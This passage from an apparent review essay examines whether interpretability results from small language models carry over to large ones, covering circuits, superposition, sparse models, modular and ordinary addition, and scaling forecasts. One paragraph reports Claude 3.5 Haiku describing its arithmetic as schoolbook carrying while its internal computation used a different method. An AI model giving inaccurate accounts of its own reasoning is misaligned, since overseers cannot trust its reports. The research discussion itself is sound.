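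This is good but narrow evidence for the fourth premise. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. They checked the steps in detail only for the name task, and only in one model family, whose members share an architecture and training data.

### Comparing families as well as sizes

Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's family can matter as much as its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, as in most deployed models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time until a model lost 80% of its ability on a task. On the name task, this meant removing one head in every Qwen model and two to five in Pythia. On repeated random tokens, it meant removing two to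 six heads in Qwen, but 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models.

Venkatesh concludes that some large models may be easier to analyse than smaller ones. That may be right, but a head can be critical without performing the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for names was in the first layer, before the model has computed who gave what to whom, so removing it may spoil the input to all the later steps. Disabling a shared set of values also affects six or seven heads at once, which makes the counts hard to compare. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data.

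*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that two models trained on code had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits sat at different depths and built up differently from layer to layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a similar result for three models with about a billion parameters each. All three formed induction heads and previous-token heads within the first 2% of training, yet they used different circuits for tasks that combine several operations. If that is also true of the largest models, a circuit found in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would not carry over to GPT-4, and outsiders would have no way to find GPT-4's own circuits.

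Some apparent differences between circuits may come from how researchers search for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, different sets of inputs produced different circuits in the same model. But the connections that recurred were enough to close more than 99% of the performance gap. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same model even if they had found the same mechanism.

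### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

A more demanding test is to use the small model's circuit to predict the large one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They listed how important each of the small model's 528 attention heads and MLP blocks was to a task, and converted the list *s* into a prediction for the large model's 700 components:

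predicted importance = s·W.

The matrix *W* specifies how much each component of one model counts towards each component of the other. Shao and colleagues trained it on several tasks by checking whether the components it selected preserved the large model's answers. They then applied it to a task they had left out of training.

The researchers scored each prediction by keeping only the components it rated highest and measuring how much of the model's performance remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Random matching scored 0.25. Predictions for left-out tasks averaged 0.44, better than the 0.38 from measuring importance directly in the large model. Those direct measurements are approximations, and the small model may give a cleaner signal.

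The results were worse for larger gaps in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5. As a control, the researchers scrambled the small model's importance list. On fairly easy science questions, the prediction scored 0.47 with the real list and 0.40 with the scrambled one, so most of the success on that task can't have come from knowing the small model's circuit.

The method partly avoids the extrapolator's circle, because it doesn't require finding the large model's circuit for the new task first. But training *W* requires running the large model on other tasks, so the method could not be used on a model that doesn't exist yet. It also predicts only where a circuit is, not what its heads do.

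### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with a large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and over 5,000 attention heads. They gave it multiple-choice questions with four answers labelled A to D. The model has to know the right answer and also name its letter, and they studied only how it names the letter.

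They found 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, that accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. To check this, they recorded the activity of these components on one question and inserted it while the model was answering another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. So the usual tools for finding circuits work on a model this large.

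The most interesting of the 45 are "correct letter" heads. An earlier head moves information about the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to attend to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues say one might have expected something closer to an induction head, with each letter copied onto the text of its answer and then read from there. The attention patterns ruled this out, so the reasonable guess suggested by a circuit from small models was wrong.

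To learn how the heads pick out a letter, the researchers compressed the queries and keys to three numbers each, with no loss of performance on the exam. Plotted in three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the numbers encode a place in a list, so that a query for "second item" would match the key of the second label. If so, the explanation should still hold when the letters are replaced with other labels.

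The account held only partly when the format of the questions changed. Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. When the answers were labelled with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the account failed altogether: the correct letter heads barely attended to the numbers, and Chinchilla itself performed badly. The heads apparently combine a general representation of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

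Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' method as a few lines of pseudocode, the form of explanation Bushnaq asked for. But they admit that names like "item number" are only approximate, and that the code would not predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They think code may be enough for a rough account of a circuit, but a detailed one has to use the underlying matrices.

Nobody could have studied this multiple-choice circuit in a smaller Chinchilla. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while the full model scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the smaller model did poorly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

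### An idea that carried over without a circuit

Small models can also be useful when none of their circuits turn up in larger ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They suspected superposition, so they built a toy model that has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

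h = W·x, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here *x* lists the strengths of the five features, *h* is the pair of numbers, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane. Two features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but the plane has no third direction at right angles to both.

The number of features the network stored depended on how often they occurred. When they were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

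The pentagon works because *b* and ReLU can remove the features that aren't present. If one feature is present with strength 1, the cosines of the angles between the vectors give a reconstruction before ReLU of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting *b* to −0.31 brings the neighbours to 0, and ReLU removes the negative numbers. This leaves only the right feature, at a strength of 0.69, which longer vectors could correct.

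The arrangement fails if two features that are not neighbours occur together. Each comes out at 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the absent feature between them at 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so only the absent one remains after the subtraction. But if each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, any given pair occurs together only 1% of the time. Storing three more features is worth a few such errors.

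Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks, like their toy model, may be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but said it was very unclear which of their results would apply to real networks. In Reutlinger and colleagues' terms, the toy model gave a how-possibly explanation.

The explanation also suggested that if a model's activity is a compressed mixture of many features, with few active at once, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be able to separate them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) lists a series of studies that used SAEs to find understandable features in language models, including Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The toy model was useful whether or not Claude contains a pentagon, because researchers learned from it what kind of thing to look for. It is unclear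 how well the idea fits large models, since the SAE for GPT-4 recovered only about 10% of the compute.

### Training models to have simple circuits

Leo Gao had also led the work on that SAE. He and his new colleagues at OpenAI object that circuits made of SAE features hide complicated computations that people only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the researchers' method as well as the model. They instead train a model whose weights are mostly zero, which leaves it little room for superposition.

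Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also gave the models a complete table of token pairs, so that the few remaining weights would not have to store one.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well when the activity of the rest of the model was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit ruined performance on the task.

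One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit begins with two neurons in the first MLP block:

| Token | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | positive | positive |
| Opening single quote | positive | negative |

An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote, whichever kind it is. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it retrieves a positive number for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. The output weights turn this number into a higher score for the matching closing quote.

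The diagram shows the entire circuit, which has nine connections. A programmer could have designed it. Its main components have 32 other connections to the rest of the network that this task doesn't use, and some of these components also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

### A failure that dense models share

Another circuit closes a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It closely resembles the hand-designed transformer that tracked depth in the four-word language. One attention head averages a signal that is active on opening brackets, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

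The hand-designed version multiplied its average by the number of tokens to recover the true depth. The trained circuit leaves out this step, so it should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. When Gao and colleagues tested this, the model started closing nested lists with a single bracket as the lists got longer. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

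Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This is better evidence of transfer than finding similar heads, because the circuit in one model predicted a failure in others that there was otherwise little reason to look for. It doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since any method based on averaging would make this mistake. The dense models were also small, so the result extends the explanation to a different kind of model but not to a much larger one.

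Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity at each stage of one model into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

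### What it would take to reach large models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to explain the most advanced models fully this way, or to build sparse models that could replace them. They have not scaled their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

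Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of the cost by starting from a dense model that already exists. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A·B.

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units on and off to find circuits, as they do with SAE features. At equal accuracy, the method used less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed, and its circuits had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues applied it to every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, and to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Working on a model that large is an advance, but a circuit within one matrix covers only a small part of how a model does a task.

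Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4. They find it plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse or dense, share certain circuit motifs. If so, researchers could study the motifs where they are easy to see and learn what to look for in the most advanced models. The name-finding circuit in Pythia is an encouraging example. But Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

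All of these circuits, from induction heads to the bracket counter, explain how a model predicts a single next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens are still hard to identify. Conversation is one such behaviour, and nobody has yet traced a circuit for it in a model of any size.

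## Addition explained at three sizes

A sum is short enough to trace through a model, which nobody can do with a whole conversation. Researchers have studied how transformers add two numbers in a tiny one-layer network, in language models with billions of parameters, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic deployed to the public. Comparing these studies is about as close as the field has come to a controlled test of the fourth premise, that large models work by the same mechanisms as small ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tiny network learned only modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, while the language models learned ordinary addition from general text.

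### A network that adds on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. You can add 5 and 9 by turning them into angles, 150° and 270°, which sum to 420°. A full turn is 360°, so 420° points the same way as 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned to add in much this way, on a clock with 113 hours. The network had one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, about 230,000 parameters. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

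The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 270° and 150°, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°.

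The network then scores each possible answer *c* by how well its angle matches that of the sum:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113.

The sum runs over five clocks, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and *αₖ* is the weight of each. Adding 1 to a number moves the hand of a clock by *k* hours out of 113. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. A single clock would leave some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. On the clock with *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. With all five clocks equally weighted, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

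Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account:

- The network's codes for the numbers consisted almost entirely of six waves, and later parts of the network used five of them.
- Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each clock, reproduced the weights from neurons to scores with an error of less than 0.55%. The formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.
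- Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

The last result is unusually strong, because the network worked better without whatever the explanation left out.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking, the sudden jump in accuracy on new examples. They tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the clock method formed gradually between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the network was still failing on new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

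### The same task with a different method

Some networks trained on this task don't use the clock method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers on a clock with 59 hours. One with ordinary attention used the clock method. Another, whose attention they fixed to weight both numbers equally, used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

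The pizza algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 8 and 6. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies the opposite way, towards 1 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 2, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, because

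|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

This roughly doubles the midpoint's angle and gives the same result for opposite directions.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which is on every line, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although those two pairs have different sums. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

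The second factor is the clock method's score, and the first shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using several circles compensates for this weakness, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three.

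As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock method. Wider networks switched later. Many networks used neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

So two networks of almost the same design can add equally well by different methods, which is another case of Russo's objection to Steel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that might cover both the clock and the pizza, but they are still different methods at the level of Bushnaq's question.

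### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) applied the clock idea to three language models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%.

Each of these numbers is a single token, so the models never see the separate digits of 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model's code for a number *a* nevertheless contains waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, together with a part that simply grows with *a*:

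code(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100].

The matrix *C* turns these nine numbers into the model's much longer vector. With one wave, the points would form a helix, like a spiral staircase that goes around once every *T* steps. With four waves, the model has four clocks on which to add 36 and 59:

| Hours on the clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
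| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

With the last clock alone, a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. The two-hour clock helps distinguish them by putting 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum, changed the first number, and then replaced the new number's code with a helix approximation of the original number's code. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the exact code. A general-purpose summary that, like the helix, used nine numbers raised it by 6.1. The helix did worse than the general summary at division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it doesn't fully explain how these models represent numbers.

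In GPT-J, the calculation has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for the answer.

This looks a lot like the one-layer network's method, but the evidence is weakest at the third step, where the addition happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that two helices go in and something close to the helix of the sum comes out, but they could not find the multiplications that the trigonometric identities require. They note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate these multiplications either. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and suggest that the clock could be one of several methods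 working together.

### A collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right. Many of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder. Each rule favours many wrong answers along with the right one, 158, but more rules favour 158 than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics",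 which is close to what the commenter on Bushnaq's note suspected of transformers in general.

They sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

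The rules are looser than their names suggest. A neuron counted as following a rule if its strongest activity overlapped with the rule's predictions by more than 60%, which means many neurons must deviate from their rules fairly often.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity repeats every 10 numbers, so it can be part of a ten-hour clock. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 needs only the result's approximate size, which the straight part of the helix and the slowest wave both provide. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real activity.

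Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that the rules can be parts of a clock. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

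The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model works out a time of day, one part of a neuron with a period of 5 responds if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another part responds if the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Llama's neurons multiply two such parts, which may be how the model gets the products that the trigonometric identities need. On its own, this neuron looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. But each neuron also adds an arrow to the plane of its group's clock, and the arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is. The arrows of a group add up to one that points to the answer on that clock.

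So both accounts are right for this layer. The analysis covers only one model, and Feucht and colleagues warn that others may work differently.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues also tested more directly whether the toy network's method carries over to Llama. Answering "What month is six months after August?" is modular addition, like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, and other researchers had already found that Llama's codes for the months form a circle. Anyone who had studied Nanda's network would reasonably expect Llama to find the answer by rotating around that circle.

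To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity from one prompt to another. When they inserted the model's activity for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, but never a month. If the model had instead rotated around a circle of 12 months, its activity would not have distinguished 14 from 2, because they are the same point on that circle.

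This method also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often answers wrongly when asked which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of the transfers from such failed questions, the model's activity contained the correct sum (30 for the October question), so it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. No one yet knows how it makes this conversion when it succeeds.

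It was reasonable to guess that Llama used the toy network's method, but the guess was wrong, even though the task was the same and Llama had the circle too. Steel's advice to check the stage where two systems are most likely to differ would have helped. Training never required Nanda's network to learn ordinary addition, whereas Llama had already learned to add for other purposes and could reuse that ability for months, weekdays and hours.

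### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). An auxiliary network imitates the model's MLP blocks using up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then graph how the active features influence one another on a particular prompt, and check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

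For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

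Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers point out that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. Asking a production model how it works therefore can't replace examining its internal computation.

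The model uses the entry for 6 + 9 outside explicit sums too. The entry becomes active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Llama similarly reuses ordinary addition in calculations with months.

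The study has large gaps. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they don't show how the model selects which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The studies of Haiku, GPT-J and Llama also explain little about how models add long numbers, which they have to write in several pieces, starting from the left. In 347 + 256, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the digits to its right produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models use a rule that looks only one digit ahead. In this example, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the ones do too, so the rule can't determine whether the first digit is 5 or 6. They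 report that the rule works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two.

### What carried over

Periodic representations appear at all three sizes. Nanda's network has five clocks, GPT-J and Llama have waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a feature in Haiku for sums that end in 5 repeats every ten numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2-XL and other models use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer and fast ones for modular arithmetic, a split similar to the one in Haiku. Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the evidence about GPT-4 is indirect because they could not have checked its circuits without its weights.

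However, finding waves in a model is weak evidence about how it adds. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number codes of every language model they examined, and also in lists of word codes that predate transformers. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text, even though a list of counts can't add.

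A better test is whether a simple probe can read a number's last digit from its code. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a 300-million-parameter transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, although its peak at period 10 was larger. This can happen when numbers with the same last digit have similar codes on average, but the individual codes are so scattered that the groups overlap. Established models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters did almost perfectly on such tests. Fu and colleagues say that researchers including Nanda and colleagues inferred too much from waves. That seems unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model did.

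The waves probably have different origins as well. Nanda's network learned its clocks from modular addition, in which nothing is special about 14 or 52 hours out of 113. Language models get periods of 2, 5 and 10 from text in which people write numbers in base ten. Fu and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately. If the origins do differ, the resemblance supports the fourth premise less than it seems to, because two kinds of model that developed similar parts for different reasons could also use them differently.

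The single, clean algorithm in Nanda's small network did not carry over to the larger models. A few lines of trigonometry explain nearly everything that network does. In GPT-J, the clock method is an approximation with a gap at the crucial step. Llama has something like it within one layer, but uses it for ordinary addition even when the question is modular. Haiku's graph shows a rough estimate and a memorised table, which could be parts of a rotation, but nobody has shown that they are.

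Researchers would probably have found the periodic representations without the toy network, though somewhat later. Nobody designed Anthropic's features to be periodic. The researchers plotted each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and a feature for numbers ending in 9 appeared as evenly spaced stripes. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, took the clock idea from Nanda and colleagues, and few people would search Llama's number codes for waves without a reason to expect them. It is also harder to see how anyone would have got from stripes to circles, and to the idea that a model could add two numbers by adding their angles, without having seen a small network that does only addition.

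## What appears only in larger models

The fifth premise, that large models add content but no new principles, would be false if some of the mechanisms GPT-4 uses to talk exist in no small model. Nobody has a full list of the mechanisms in any large model, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from how behaviour changes with size, and from whether anyone could have predicted those changes by studying smaller models.

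### What small runs predict

In its 2023 report, OpenAI tested two forecasts about GPT-4. One was the forecast of its final loss, which OpenAI made from models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. The other concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

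−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k).

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group on 10% of its attempts. If *k* were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computation would halve the left side and raise the pass rate to 32%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast of GPT-4's performance on the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

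These forecasts cover only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts. They show that small runs can predict how reliably a large model will do something that small models already do occasionally. They can't show when a model will start to do something that smaller models never do, and premise 5 depends on those cases.

The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. If a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, he has made a bad decision even if he wins, because the bet loses $85 on average. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The decline probably occurred because good bets in the prompt's examples turned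 out well and bad bets turned out badly, so the examples fit both the correct rule, judging a bet by its average outcome, and the wrong rule, judging it by its actual result. A model that is better at learning from examples can also be better at learning the wrong rule.

### When the recipe changes

OpenAI's loss forecast also relied on training all the models by the same method. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All the losses were measured on text from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. These correspond to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

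METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted 13 of these losses against the models' release dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

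The bend doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2023 forecast, because that curve related loss to computation under one method, while METR's lines are plotted against calendar time. Companies can change both the amount of computation and the method from one year to the next. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time as it used its spare computing power. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to improve on it.

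Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, the loss per token can change even if the model predicts the text no better. He also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact. He doubts it, but can't rule it out because OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

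Changing the training recipe can move such curves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the newer text gave the same test results as the oldest with a twelfth of the computation. Newer architectures and training methods cut the computation by a further factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that better text matters less for large models, which have room to store useless material along with the useful. Their result may therefore be another that doesn't carry over from small models to large ones.

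### More ability at the same loss

A model can also gain abilities without any change in its loss. Companies now follow next-token training with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage but does not depend on the second. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported the figures he gave for OpenAI's models. The last column is an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

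| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly notes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years.

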